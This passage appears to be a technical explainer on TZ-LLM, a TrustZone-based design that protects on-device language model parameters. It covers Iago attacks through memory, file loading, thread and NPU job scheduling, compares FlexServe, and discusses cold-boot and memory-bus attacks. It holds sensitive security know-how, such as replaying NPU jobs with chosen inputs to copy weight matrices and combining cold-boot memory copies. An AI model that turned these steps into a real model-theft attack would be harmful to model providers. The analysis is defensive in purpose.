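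### The original attack

The simplest example uses two system calls. A program asks the kernel for 1,024 bytes of new memory, then asks it to read data from a file into that memory. The kernel should return the address of unused memory, but a malicious kernel returns an address on the program's stack. The stack holds the return address, which is the location of the code to run when the current function ends. The data from the file overwrites the return address, and because the kernel chose the data, it controls what the program does next.

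The program relied on new memory never overlapping memory already in use. Standard C libraries do too, so the attack also works on programs that don't make these two calls directly. Checkoway and Shacham took control of a four-line program that only requested 100 bytes of memory, and made a server built with OpenSSL reveal its private key. They tested the attack on ordinary Linux without a protection system, so they don't claim to have broken Overshadow. The malicious kernel needed only about 700 lines of new or changed code.

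Another Iago attack exploits the process ID, the number that the kernel assigns to each process. The Apache web server mixed this ID and the time into its random numbers so that no two processes would produce the same ones. By returning the same ID and time as before, a malicious kernel could make Apache accept a recorded connection a second time, which might repeat a payment. A defence that checked only whether the ID correctly identified the process would miss this attack, because Apache also relied on the ID to keep its random numbers from repeating.

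Checkoway and Shacham considered only single numbers returned by the kernel. Wang and colleagues use the term "Iago attack" more broadly, to include forged file contents and work that the REE runs in the wrong order.

### Outsource and verify

The general remedy, known as outsource and verify, is to let the untrusted system do the work but check the result before using it. *Dancing with Giants* (Zhou, Yu and Gligor, 2014) proposed this for small trusted programs that need services from a large operating system. TZ-LLM's design follows the same principle.

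Checking the operating system's answers is only worthwhile if it takes much less code and knowledge than producing them. *Securing Access to Untrusted Services From TEEs with GateKeeper* (2022) gives examples of easy and hard checks. When a program opens a file, the operating system returns a number to identify it. A malicious system could return a number that already belongs to another open file, but the program can detect this by keeping a list of the numbers in use. When a program asks for a second name, or link, for an existing file, a malicious system could create a new file instead. To detect that, the trusted side has to check that the file system has changed correctly, which requires much more knowledge of the file system.

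A full solution can take a lot of work. *BesFS* (Shinde, 2018) specifies a file system interface that is provably safe from Iago attacks, and the proof has 118 lemmas and 3,676 lines of proof scripts. TZ-LLM avoids most of this work because it mainly needs to read a model file whose correct contents are known in advance. It doesn't need to verify where Linux stores the file or how Linux finds it.

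Wang and colleagues identify four interfaces that an attacker could use for Iago attacks.

| Interface | Why TZ-LLM needs the REE | What the attacker can falsify | What the TEE does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory scaling | Linux owns the free memory | The address of a new block | Checks that the block is next to the previous ones |
| Model loading | Linux manages the file system | The contents of the file | Verifies the contents with checksums |
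| CPU thread scheduling | Linux shares the processor cores among programs | The order in which threads run | Keeps the threads' locks in the TEE |
| NPU job scheduling | Linux manages the NPU's queue | Which secure job runs, and when | Checks that the job is valid, unused and next in order |

### Memory scaling: one acceptable address

Suppose the secure region for the parameters starts at 4,096 MB in physical memory and is 1,024 MB long, so it ends at 5,120 MB. The LLM TA needs another 256 MB, and the TEE's operating system requests it from Linux. The table shows what could happen if the TEE accepted any address Linux returned.

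| Address returned | What is there | What could go wrong without a check |
|---|---|---|
| 5,120 MB | The block directly after the secure region | Nothing, because this is the correct answer |
| 5,632 MB | Ordinary memory after a gap of 512 MB | The TEE extends the region by 256 MB, to 5,376 MB, but the LLM TA decrypts the parameters at 5,632 MB, where Linux can read them |
| 4,608 MB | Parameters that the LLM TA has already decrypted | The LLM TA overwrites parameters it still needs |
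| 2,048 MB | In this example, the LLM TA's code | The LLM TA overwrites its own code |

The second row shows the most direct way to steal the model. The TEE could avoid the leak by extending the region to the end of the returned block, but the region would then include the gap. Linux would lose access to 512 MB that it might still be using, and would probably crash. The last two rows resemble Checkoway and Shacham's example, in which supposedly new memory overlaps memory already in use.

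The contiguity check rules out all three false addresses. If the region starts at address B and the blocks already in it have a total size of S, the next block must start at

B + S = 4,096 + 1,024 = 5,120 MB.

The TEE keeps both numbers itself. With 4 KB pages, a board with 16 GB of memory has about four million possible starting addresses, and only one passes the check.

The TEE therefore knows the correct address before it asks. It still needs Linux to move its data out of the block, so an honest answer effectively means that the block is ready. If the attacker reports that the block is ready before Linux has moved the data, the TEE takes the block and Linux loses the data. This may crash the phone, but it does not reveal any parameters.

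The check has two gaps that Wang and colleagues don't discuss. The first block has no earlier block to be checked against, so the TEE needs a trusted value for B, which it could get from settings that secure boot verifies. The TEE also needs to know where the region must end. Otherwise, a series of blocks that each pass the check could extend into other memory, such as the region that holds the KV cache and the LLM TA's libraries.

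Other designs have to store more information to check the operating system's answers. *TrustShadow* (2017) describes a system that uses TrustZone to protect ordinary programs while Linux continues to handle their system calls. The system compares the address of each new memory area with the program's stack, its heap and a record of its other memory areas, and kills the program if they overlap. In Wu and colleagues' FlexServe, protected pages can be anywhere in memory, so the monitor cannot predict the next address and has to check that each page is ordinary memory and is not already protected. A record with one bit for every 4 KB page takes only 512 KB for 16 GB of memory, but the monitor has to keep it correct as pages gain and lose protection.

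Checkoway and Shacham asked whether trusted code could verify a kernel's behaviour with a fixed amount of stored information, however long the program runs. TZ-LLM comes close to this for memory scaling. It needs to store only the start, end and limit of each region, because it gives up the ability to use scattered memory.

### Model loading: checking the file's contents

Linux reads the encrypted parameters from flash, so an attacker who controls Linux can return anything in their place. The attacker can alter the file, swap two layers, or report that a read has finished when it has not started.

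Encryption stops the attacker from reading the parameters but not from changing them. In some common modes, flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. Wang and colleagues don't explain how a forged file could expose the model, but there are at least two possibilities. If the file also gives the sizes of the model's matrices, a false size could make the LLM TA write past the end of a buffer and give the attacker control of the TA. Changes to the parameters could also make the model's answers reveal more about the unchanged parameters.

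TZ-LLM uses checksums to detect forged content. A checksum is a short value computed from the data, which the LLM TA compares with the value for the genuine file. The timing matters because TZ-LLM loads each block while it is still open to the REE. Suppose that the LLM TA computed the checksum first and closed the block afterwards:

1. Linux loads the genuine data.
2. The LLM TA computes the checksum, which is correct.
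3. The attacker replaces the data.
4. The TEE closes the block.
5. The LLM TA decrypts the forged data.

This is a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. To stop it, the TEE must close the block before computing the checksum. The TZASC then prevents any further changes.

Wang and colleagues don't say when TZ-LLM computes the checksum. Their memory interface suggests that it does so safely, after the REE has lost access to the block, because the LLM TA can't access a block that is still open to the REE. If another component computes the checksum, its developers have to ensure the same order.

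### What the checksum needs

The LLM TA also needs a correct value to compare the checksum with. If that value is in an unprotected file next to the model, an attacker can replace both. The provider could put the value in the LLM TA's signed program, or sign it separately so that the LLM TA can verify it.

A simple checksum, such as the CRCs that detect errors in network traffic, only protects against accidental changes, because an attacker can change the data so that the CRC still matches. A cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, makes it infeasible to find different data with the same hash. The provider could also use authenticated encryption, which detects altered ciphertext during decryption and requires a secret key to produce a valid check value.

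One checksum for the whole file would defeat TZ-LLM's method of starting work before it has loaded all the parameters. The LLM TA would have to wait for the last byte before it could trust the first layer. It therefore needs a separate check for each part of the file. A 32-byte hash for every megabyte of Llama-3-8B would take up

7,900 × 32 bytes ≈ 253 KB,

which is tiny compared with the model. Each hash also has to belong to a particular position. Otherwise the attacker could supply the genuine data for one layer when the LLM TA asked for another.

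A matching checksum does not prove that the file is the latest version. An attacker can save an old model file with its genuine signature and hashes, then restore them after an update. Restoring the old file does not by itself expose the new parameters, but it might bring back a flaw that the update was meant to fix. If the hashes did not identify the version, the attacker could also combine layers from two versions.

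To prevent this, the TEE has to store the lowest version it will accept where Linux cannot reset it. Many phones have a small area of flash that only accepts changes authenticated with a key held by the TEE, which would be enough for a version number. Changing the model key with each update would not be sufficient, because the attacker could also restore the old encrypted key, which the TEE could still decrypt. Wang and colleagues do not say where the reference checksums come from or describe any protection against old versions.

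The saved start-up state has a related problem even if no one tampers with it. TZ-LLM restores the same state for every request, so if the state contains a random number generator's seed, the LLM TA could produce the same random numbers each time. Checkoway and Shacham's attack on Apache exploited repeated random numbers. Repeated random choices in the model's answers would do little harm, but repeating random values used for encryption could expose data. The LLM TA can avoid this by getting a new seed from the TEE after restoring the state.

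FlexServe has a harder task when it writes KV cache pages to flash and reads them back. These pages change as the user talks to the model, so the provider can't supply their hashes. The secure world has to make a new check value each time it writes a page and keep track of which copy is current. Otherwise an attacker could return an older, once-valid copy.

### Thread scheduling: running work in the wrong order

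A traditional TEE gives each TA only one thread, a sequence of instructions that can run on a processor core. The LLM TA needs several threads to use several cores at once. TZ-LLM pairs each one with a "shadow thread" in the client application. When Linux runs the shadow thread, it executes an *smc* that starts or resumes the real thread in the TEE. This lets Linux share the cores fairly among all the phone's programs, but also lets an attacker decide which of the LLM TA's threads runs first.

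Suppose thread A verifies a block of the model file, and thread B decrypts it and uses the parameters. The attacker forges the block and runs B before A.

| What Linux does | Without a lock | With a lock in the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Runs thread B | B uses the forged block | B finds that the block is not ready and waits |
| Runs thread B again | B continues to use the forged block | B checks again and waits |
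| Runs thread A | A detects the forgery too late | A detects the forgery and rejects the block |

The lock can be as simple as a value in secure memory that records whether the block is ready. Thread A changes the value only after verifying the block. Linux can wake thread B any number of times, but it cannot change the value. If Linux never runs thread A, the model stops working, which is denial of service rather than theft.

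TZ-LLM keeps both the locks and the threads' saved register contents in the TEE. If they were in Linux's memory, the attacker could change a lock to mark the block as ready, or change the saved registers to make a thread resume at a different instruction. The TEE must also refuse if Linux tries to resume the same thread on two cores at once, since both cores would then use the same stack.

Locks enforce only the order that the program's developers thought to require. If they left out a lock, a normal scheduler might run the threads in a harmful order once in a million times, so tests could easily miss the bug. An attacker who controls the scheduler can produce that order deliberately.

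*AsyncShock* exploited this in Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program, called an enclave, from the operating system. According to *Security Analysis of Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2016), the attack forced threads out of the enclave at chosen moments. It could then make one thread use memory that another had freed, or change data after a thread had checked it. Keeping the locks in the TEE would not prevent such an attack on TZ-LLM if the LLM TA's code used them incorrectly.

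### How such defences fail in practice

The code that checks the answers can contain mistakes. The GateKeeper paper's automatic tool, GKVulnChk, found a flaw in Graphene-SGX, a system for running ordinary Linux programs in an enclave. The flaw was in the layer meant to protect the program's access to files, and it allowed the attack in which two open files receive the same number.

Not every program that uses an untrusted operating system is vulnerable. Cui, Zhao and Lie observed that a false answer causes harm only if the program uses it unsafely. They built Emilia, a tool that looks for these unsafe uses by running existing programs and feeding them unexpected answers to their system calls.

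TZ-LLM is less exposed to Iago attacks than the programs that Checkoway and Shacham attacked. When the LLM TA needs new memory, the trusted operating system in the TEE chooses the virtual address, and Linux supplies only the physical memory. The attack on OpenSSL therefore would not work in the same way, even though the LLM TA contains OpenSSL. Checkoway and Shacham recommended protecting specialised programs with a small, carefully designed interface to the operating system, and four interfaces are far easier to examine than all the system calls of Linux.

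The list covers only services that the REE provides to the TEE, but requests from the REE to the TEE also carry data that the attacker controls. *A Tale of Two Worlds* explains that the software supporting an enclave has to clean up the processor's state and safely copy input and output data whenever control crosses the boundary. The LLM TA must take the same care when it receives a prompt. If it checked the prompt's length in memory shared with Linux and then read the length again, an attacker could increase the length between the two reads and make the LLM TA write past the end of a buffer. Copying the length and the prompt into secure memory before checking them prevents this.

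Developers could test TZ-LLM much as Emilia tests other programs. Wang and colleagues added only 197 lines to the Linux TrustZone driver for memory scaling and 167 to the NPU driver for job scheduling. A tester could modify this code to return wrong addresses and run jobs out of order, and alter the client application to return forged data and resume threads at random. These tests could find missing checks before an attacker did, though they would not prove that the TEE rejects every false answer.

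## Iago attacks on secure NPU jobs

Linux decides when each of TZ-LLM's secure NPU jobs runs. An attacker who controls Linux can therefore request a job that the LLM TA never prepared, request the same job twice, or request jobs out of order. The TZASC can't stop this, because it allows secure jobs to read the parameters regardless of when they run, so the NPU driver in the TEE has to check each request.

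### What a secure NPU job consists of

A job is one piece of work for the NPU, such as multiplying activations by a weight matrix. Wang and colleagues call the data that defines a job its execution context.

| Part of the job | Purpose | What an attacker could do by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Register commands | The job's code, which tells the NPU what to compute | Make the NPU do a different computation |
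| I/O page table | Translates the addresses that the NPU uses into physical addresses | Make the same commands use different memory |
| Input buffers | Hold the activations and the parameters | Choose the numbers that the NPU multiplies |
| Output buffer | Receives the result | Give the next operation a false result |

TZ-LLM keeps all of this in secure memory, where Linux cannot read or change it.

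*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) shows how a job can go wrong when untrusted software writes its settings. The paper's accelerator needs 12 register writes for one matrix multiplication, including the addresses and sizes of the matrices and a start bit. It runs with whatever settings are in its registers when the start bit arrives, so one changed address can send the result to the wrong buffer. In a software model, checking each write separately let through jobs that mixed writes from two approved jobs, but checking the whole job let none of them through.

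An attacker can't mix jobs this way in TZ-LLM because the TEE driver sets up and starts each job itself. The attacker can only choose which complete job to request and when.

### Why scheduling stays in Linux

An NPU driver has a data plane and a control plane. The data plane prepares each job's execution context, writes to the NPU's registers to start the job, and receives the interrupt when the job ends. The control plane configures the NPU, manages its power and clock frequency, and schedules jobs.

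TZ-LLM puts only the NPU driver's data plane in the TEE. A second full driver there would add at least 60,000 lines of code, and each switch between drivers would take 32 milliseconds. Leaving the job queue in Linux also lets Linux share the NPU between the language model and other apps, which it can do only if it has access to the waiting jobs of both.

The control plane doesn't need access to a job's memory or the NPU's registers and interrupts while the job is running. It interacts with the data plane only when a job joins the queue, starts or finishes. In an ordinary driver, these interactions are function calls, which TZ-LLM replaces with *smc* calls between Linux and the TEE.

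### From the LLM TA to the NPU and back

A secure job goes through these steps:

1. The LLM TA issues the job, whose execution context is in secure memory.
2. The TEE driver gives the job the next sequence number and puts an empty placeholder, called a shadow job, in the Linux driver's queue.
3. When the shadow job reaches the front of the queue, the Linux driver hands the NPU to the TEE driver.
4. The TEE driver switches the NPU to secure mode, following the order described in the section on DMA.
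5. The TEE driver checks that the LLM TA has prepared the job, that the job has not already run, and that its sequence number is the next one due.
6. The TEE driver starts the job and waits for the NPU's interrupt, which goes directly to the TEE.
7. The TEE driver returns the NPU to non-secure mode and tells Linux that the shadow job is complete. Linux discards it and schedules the next job.

The shadow job contains no commands or addresses, so an attacker gains nothing by copying or altering it. El-Hadedy's system needs more protection because the real job passes through the untrusted software. A separate trusted board encrypts and authenticates each job, and a hardware gate in front of the accelerator verifies it. Each job also carries a session number, because a restart clears the gate's record of earlier jobs.

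### Three jobs and three attacks

Suppose the LLM TA has issued three jobs, each using the previous one's result. Job 1 has finished, jobs 2 and 3 are waiting, and the next number due is 2. The table shows what happens when Linux requests different jobs.

| Linux requests | Attack | Has the LLM TA prepared it? | Has it already run? | Is its number due? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 2 | None | Yes | No | Yes | The job runs |
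| Job 4 | Unauthorised launch | No | No | No | The TEE driver refuses |
| Job 1 | Replay | Yes | Yes | No | The TEE driver refuses |
| Job 3 | Reordering | Yes | No | No | The TEE driver refuses |

Without these checks, job 4 could run with an incomplete execution context. Job 1 could overwrite a buffer that the LLM TA is now using for something else. Job 3 could read its input buffer before job 2 has filled it, and so use data from an earlier computation.

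The sequence number alone would stop all three attacks in this example, but it isn't always enough. After job 3 finishes, the next expected number is 4. If Linux requests job 4 before the LLM TA has prepared it, the number is correct, and only the check for a prepared job prevents the launch.

According to Wang and colleagues, that check ensures that a job has been initialised "but not yet issued". Here "issued" must mean sent to the NPU, since the TEE driver has already put the job's placeholder in Linux's queue.

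The TEE driver must also mark a job as used before starting it. Otherwise, Linux might request job 2 from two processor cores at the same time, and both requests could pass the check before the driver recorded either. El-Hadedy's WADJET design explicitly requires this. Wang and colleagues don't say when their driver updates its record.

The driver could avoid most of these problems by ignoring Linux's choice of job. It can determine which job is next, just as the TEE can determine the correct address when it requests more memory. The driver could run that job whenever Linux hands over the NPU, or return the NPU if no job is ready, so Linux would control only the timing.

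Enforcing a single order for the jobs helps keep the driver small, because the driver doesn't have to work out which jobs depend on which. This is stricter than the mathematics requires. For example, the multiplications that produce a layer's keys and values use the same input, so either could safely run first.

Earlier systems covered these attacks less completely or needed different hardware. According to El-Hadedy's comparison, StrongBox detects a changed order of tasks but does not describe protection against repeated ones. CAGE also checks the order, but its designers proposed version numbers to prevent the reuse of old tasks and did not implement them. Graviton, a design for secure GPUs, uses a counter to detect dropped, repeated and reordered commands, but it needs a modified GPU, which its prototype emulated in software.

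### How a wrong job could expose the parameters

Running the wrong job first violates the integrity of the computation, so the model produces wrong results. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit such errors to steal the model, but they don't demonstrate a leak. The following hypothetical examples describe what could happen without the checks.

The clearest case is a replay after the model has finished its answer. By then the LLM TA has freed the activations and Linux has their memory back, but the first layers' parameters may still be in secure memory. If Linux could rerun an old job from the first layer, and the NPU could reach ordinary memory in secure mode, the job would read its input from, and write its output to, memory that the attacker now controls.

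The layer computes Y = XW, and the attacker can now choose X. If each row of X contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, each row of Y is a copy of one row of W. A job prepared for a 512-token prompt has 512 rows, so

4,096 ÷ 512 = 8 replays

would reveal a whole matrix with 4,096 rows. The attacker would not have changed the job or read secure memory directly.

The replay check prevents this. Blocking the NPU from ordinary memory during secure jobs would prevent it too. The job could then use only secure memory, so the attacker would have to get the information out through something the LLM TA releases.

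If the LLM TA has reused a job's output buffer to hold the text of its answer, replaying that job could overwrite the text with raw activations, which the LLM TA might then send to the client application. An attacker who also knew the matching inputs could begin to solve for the parameters. The leak would be small, because an answer takes up only a few kilobytes.

An attacker who could skip or repeat chosen jobs could also compare the resulting answers and learn more about particular layers than they could from ordinary answers. An ordinary answer depends on all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, which makes it hard to infer any single matrix.

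Text is still a very slow way to copy a model. Each token carries at most 17 bits, and the 7.9 GB of parameters contain about 63 billion bits, so even a perfect attack would need

63 billion ÷ 17 ≈ 3.7 billion tokens.

At ten tokens per second, that would take about 12 years. An attacker who needed only the difference from a public model could need far fewer tokens. So the most serious danger is a job that writes to memory Linux can read, but altered answers could still help someone copy a fine-tuned model.

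### What Linux can still do

The checks don't force Linux to run a job, so an attacker can delay job 2 or remove its shadow job from the queue. If the sequence number must match exactly, as TZ-LLM's design implies, job 3 cannot run until job 2 has finished, and the model stops, resulting in denial of service. This strict rule still suits inference better than the one in El-Hadedy's gate, which accepts any number higher than the last and so lets an attacker withhold one job and run the later ones. In a language model, that would amount to skipping a multiplication, and the next operation might use whatever the output buffer already contained.

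Delaying a job is harmless only if its data stays unchanged in memory. The LLM TA must not change a buffer or release any parameters that a waiting job needs, even if Linux reports a memory shortage. Otherwise an attacker could delay a job until its data had changed, then run it once, in the correct order, on the wrong data.

Linux can also measure how long each secure job takes, which may reveal something about the model's structure, as the section on side channels explains.

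The control plane gives the attacker another option that Wang and colleagues don't discuss. Linux manages the NPU's power and clock frequency, and a chip that runs too fast for its voltage can make arithmetic errors. If the hardware lets Linux choose unsafe settings, an attacker might corrupt a secure job that passed every check. Keeping Linux away from the job's memory and registers would not prevent this. Hardware or trusted firmware could enforce safe limits. Alternatively, the TEE driver could check the settings before each job, as long as Linux could not change them while the job was running.

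### FlexServe's driver sandbox

In FlexServe, the secure world calls Linux's own NPU driver, which the Flex-Monitor has placed in a sandbox. Linux therefore doesn't choose which secure task to run, and there are no shadow jobs. This design removes the requests that an attacker could forge, repeat or reorder in TZ-LLM.

However, each task now passes through a driver that Linux controls the rest of the time. Wu and colleagues accept this because they consider launching an NPU task to be "a stateless operation". If they are right, the result depends only on the task, not on anything left over from Linux's use of the driver. They repeat the claim in their June 2026 revision.

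The claim is plausible for the hardware they used. A task's commands specify its computation, and Moon and colleagues found that Rockchip's NPU has no interface for loading new firmware. But several other kinds of state could matter. Wu and colleagues don't list them, so the following table is inferred from how such a driver works.

| State left from earlier use | How it could affect a secure task | What would prevent this |
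|---|---|---|
| The driver's code | Altered code could change, skip or repeat the task | Verifying the code, or never letting Linux write to it |
| The driver's data | An altered pointer could make genuine code act on the wrong task or run the wrong function | Starting from a clean copy of the data |
| The NPU's registers | A setting that the task doesn't overwrite could change the result | Resetting the NPU |
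| The NPU's I/O page table | The right address could lead to the wrong data | Setting the table for every task |
| Clock and power settings | Unsafe settings could cause errors | Enforcing safe limits |

The I/O page table is an example. Wu and colleagues report that a table covers only 4 GB of addresses, so their system has to switch tables to let the NPU use 8 GB of memory. The same address can therefore refer to different parameters at different times, and the launch is stateless only if the system selects the right table each time. TZ-LLM makes this dependency explicit by including the table in the job.

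The driver's code and data matter most, because Linux can write to both between secure tasks. Wu and colleagues describe a hash check for the Flex-Monitor but not for the NPU driver. Hashing the driver's code alone would not be enough, because an attacker could alter the data the code uses.

In FlexServe, an attacker who altered the driver could mount the attacks that TZ-LLM's checks prevent. The driver might repeat a task, skip one or run two in the wrong order, and FlexServe describes no sequence numbers that would reveal this. FlexServe signs each answer to prove that it came from the genuine inference program, but if the driver had corrupted a task undetected, the program would sign the wrong answer.

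The consequences for the parameters would be less serious, because even an altered driver couldn't make the NPU write outside protected memory. The driver might still influence the model's answers, or store information it read from the NPU's registers, which Linux could collect later.

The Flex-Monitor could keep a clean copy of the driver for secure tasks and never give Linux access to it. If launching a job is stateless, as claimed, the copy would not need any information about what Linux's driver had been doing.

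Accelerators with loadable firmware would also need protection from malicious firmware. Such firmware, as in the MOLE attack, could alter later secure tasks even if the driver was genuine and each task's commands were correct.

### Which design trusts more code?

FlexServe trusts more code than TZ-LLM to run its NPU jobs correctly. TZ-LLM relies on about 1,000 lines written for secure jobs, while FlexServe relies on Linux's existing driver and a monitor of about 4,500 lines. Wu and colleagues say that reusing the driver minimises the TCB. This is true compared with putting a second full driver in the secure world, but TZ-LLM shows that a much smaller driver is possible.

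The exact difference is unclear because the estimate of 60,000 lines includes the parts of Linux that the driver uses, and Wu and colleagues don't say how many of these they put in the sandbox. If the sandbox contains all of them, FlexServe has to trust far more code. If the driver calls some of them in ordinary Linux, Linux can return false results, so the sandbox is also exposed to Iago attacks.

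FlexServe and TZ-LLM are closer on secrecy. FlexServe's limits on the NPU's memory access still apply even if the driver misbehaves, but in TZ-LLM, a flaw in the NPU driver could expose the model's parameters directly.

FlexServe's inference program has also lost some of its size advantage. The June text reports 8,300 lines, up from 3,300 earlier. Some of this code comes from a community project that reverse-engineered Rockchip's NPU, because Rockchip's closed software runs only complete models and would not let FlexServe manage the individual steps.

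### What the protection costs

Both designs are much faster than reinitialising a driver. FlexServe switches the NPU's mode about 150 times as fast, and its protection adds 1.59% to the time needed to launch a task.

TZ-LLM's sharing overhead is at most 5.7% of the decoding time and comes from the *smc* calls for shadow jobs, the changes to memory and register permissions, and interrupt routing. Wang and colleagues also found that when another app used the NPU, the language model slowed down by up to 3.0% more than when both ran in Linux. These figures are shares of a whole inference, so they don't show whether a single switch is faster in TZ-LLM or FlexServe.

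On Llama-3-8B, the NPU makes prefill 12.5 times as fast but decoding only 1.3 times as fast, because decoding processes one token at a time and leaves most of the NPU's computing power unused. In tests on four models, TZ-LLM decoded between 0.9% and 23.2% faster than a TEE with only a CPU.

A provider could therefore use the NPU only for prefill and run decoding on the CPU. If each multiplication by a weight matrix is one job, a 200-token answer from Llama-3-8B needs about 45,000 secure jobs during decoding and 225 during prefill. Decoding on the CPU would remove more than 99% of these jobs, along with most of the attacker's chances to interfere. Prefill would still need the checks, since a single successful replay could expose part of a matrix.

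## Why physical attacks are excluded

TZ-LLM's threat model excludes "physical attacks on memory confidentiality", in which someone reads the parameters from the phone's memory chips or from the wires that connect the chips to the processor. Wang and colleagues justify this in three sentences, which amount to a four-step argument:

1. TrustZone does not encrypt memory.
2. Software that runs on TrustZone cannot make up for this. (They leave this step implicit.)
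3. Future hardware will encrypt memory.
4. The problem is therefore separate from the design of TZ-LLM.

The TZASC checks requests on their way to main memory, but someone who connects equipment directly to the memory chips bypasses it. *YAVIN* (2026), a paper on processing data inside memory chips, lists three physical threats to data outside the processor: probing the memory bus (the wires to the chips), cold-boot extraction and active tampering.

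The exclusion of physical attacks covers reading memory, but not every attack that requires having the phone in hand. For example, measuring the phone's power use or electromagnetic emissions is a side-channel attack, which the threat model excludes for a different reason.

### Cold-boot attacks

A phone's main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the phone has to refresh it many times a second. When the power goes off, the charges fade over seconds, or more slowly if the chips are cold. In a cold-boot attack, the attacker cuts the power while secrets are in memory and reads them before they fade, either by restarting the device with their own program or by moving the chips to another machine. Firmware that clears the memory at startup can stop the first method but not the second, because the phone's firmware never runs on the other machine.

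What the attacker would get from TZ-LLM depends on when they cut the power. The table is for Llama-3-8B.

| When the power goes off | Parameters in memory | User's data in memory |
|---|---|---|
| During prefill | The layers loaded so far | The prompt and part of the KV cache |
| During decoding | All 7.9 GB | The prompt, the KV cache and the answer so far |
| After the answer, with 20% of the parameters cached | About 1.6 GB | None in the TEE, if it has cleared the KV cache and activations |
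| After Linux has taken back all the memory | None | None in the TEE |

A device owner who wants the model can ask for a long answer and cut the power during decoding, when all the parameters are in memory. Emptying the cache between requests therefore does little to protect the model, but clearing the KV cache helps a user whose phone is stolen. With FlexServe, a thief who could read the memory might recover old conversations from its saved KV caches.

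The attacker may not need to read the parameters from main memory. If the model key is there, they can use it to decrypt the model file in flash. Wang and colleagues don't say where the TEE keeps this key while the model is running.

Some bits will have faded by the time the attacker reads them. But every customer's phone holds the same parameters, so an attacker can combine copies from several phones. If 1% of the bits in each copy are wrong, and the errors are independent, taking the majority value from three copies leaves

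3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03% of the bits wrong.

### Could software encrypt the memory?

Software can keep small secrets out of external memory by storing them in memory inside the processor chip. Trusted Firmware-A, an open-source implementation of Arm's Secure Monitor, runs entirely from this on-chip memory when it is set up for Arm's newer security architecture, so someone who probes the external memory can't read its code or data. TZ-LLM could protect its model key the same way.

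The parameters are far too large for this. A single matrix in Llama-3-8B can have 4,096 × 14,336 entries, which take up 59 MB at one byte each. The LLM TA could in principle keep the parameters encrypted in main memory and decrypt a small piece at a time into on-chip memory. But it would have to decrypt nearly the whole model again for every token. Wang and colleagues measured 0.9 seconds to decrypt 8 GB, so a 200-token answer would need about

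200 × 0.9 = 180 seconds

of extra work. The NPU would also have to read its weights from the on-chip memory. So software could supply what TrustZone lacks, but only by making the model too slow to use. Hardware avoids this cost by putting an encryption engine in the memory controller, where it can encrypt and decrypt data as it passes.

### When the attacker owns the phone

TZ-LLM's threat model includes a curious owner as well as a malicious app, which makes excluding physical attacks harder to justify. The owner always has physical access to the phone and can open it, and nobody will notice if they damage it.

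Wang and colleagues don't respond to this objection, but there are two possible replies. One is that physical attacks take more effort. A software exploit works on every phone with the same flaw, and anyone can download it once it's published. A physical attack takes equipment and skill, and the attacker has to repeat it on each phone. The need to repeat it protects users well, because stealing the private data of a million people would mean opening a million phones.

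The other argument for excluding physical attacks is that phone memory is hard to reach. Server memory comes on removable modules, but many phones have the memory chip soldered directly on top of the processor, which hides the connections between them. To move the memory or tap those connections, an attacker would have to separate the two packages without destroying either. In a cold-boot attack, the attacker would have only seconds to do this.

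These obstacles make an attack more expensive, but the attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt destroyed a $1,000 phone and one attempt in 20 worked, the attacker would spend an average of $20,000 on phones, which is 2% of the cost of a model that took $1 million to develop. People who downloaded the stolen parameters would not need any of the equipment used in the attack.

Excluding physical attacks leaves a gap in the protection of a valuable model. TZ-LLM can stop a phone's owner who attacks through software, but it doesn't claim to stop one who takes the phone apart.

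### What Arm's newer hardware would change

The future hardware that Wang and colleagues cite is Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) explains that CCA adds two "worlds" to TrustZone's two: a root world for the Secure Monitor and a realm world for protected virtual machines. The Granule Protection Check keeps the worlds' memory separate.

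That check alone would not stop a cold-boot attack, so CCA also includes memory encryption. According to SemiAccurate's *ARM talks security, CCA, and Realms* (2021), the monitor's memory and TrustZone's memory each have their own temporary key. In slides for a talk, Arm (2022) described the encryption of realm memory as "mainly for reboot attacks".

Arm's CCA security model (2021), for example, requires that a full system reset erase any temporary data or make it unusable, and recommends doing so by replacing the root keys for protected memory. The old contents may still be in the chips, but they can't be decrypted without the old key. This would also solve the earlier problem of a restart leaving the parameters in memory after the firmware has lost track of the secure region.

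CCA can give each protected virtual machine a separate encryption context, but the specification for its underlying hardware, the Realm Management Extension, makes this optional (Arm, 2021, revised December 2025). TrustZone's secure world has only one context, so the LLM TA would share it with all the other TAs, which are untrusted in TZ-LLM's threat model.

The specification also casts doubt on the claim that memory encryption is separate from TZ-LLM's design. Under Arm's encryption rules, a page does not keep its contents when it moves between worlds. TZ-LLM relies on such a move each time the TEE closes the memory holding a newly loaded block, so on CCA hardware the loaded data would immediately become unreadable.

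The LLM TA could get round this by copying each piece of the file from a small open buffer into secure memory, then verifying and decrypting it there, although Wang and colleagues don't discuss this option. The hardware would fix the physical problem, but the way the model loads would have to change, bringing back the extra copying that TZ-LLM was designed to avoid.

It is also unclear when phones will have this hardware. The Realm Management Extension is an optional part of Arm's architecture, and although Arm lists mobile devices among its uses, Wang and colleagues found no mobile devices with it when they wrote. It is uncertain whether any phone released since then has it, and a provider would have to check each model of phone for memory encryption before relying on it.

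### Attacks on encrypted server memory

Servers have had memory encryption for years, but three physical attacks published in 2025 defeat the protection it gives TEEs. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | What the interposer does | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Records data on the bus | The key that an Intel SGX server uses to prove it is genuine |
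| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects memory accesses | Read and write access to memory protected by Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records data on the bus | Keys from Intel SGX and TDX and from AMD SEV-SNP |

SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP are the server makers' equivalents of a TEE. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers could build the WireTap interposer from second-hand electronics, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that they extracted the key within 45 minutes. Battering RAM, an attack developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also affects AMD servers. Its developers say that a data centre maintenance worker, for example, could carry it out without leaving a trace.

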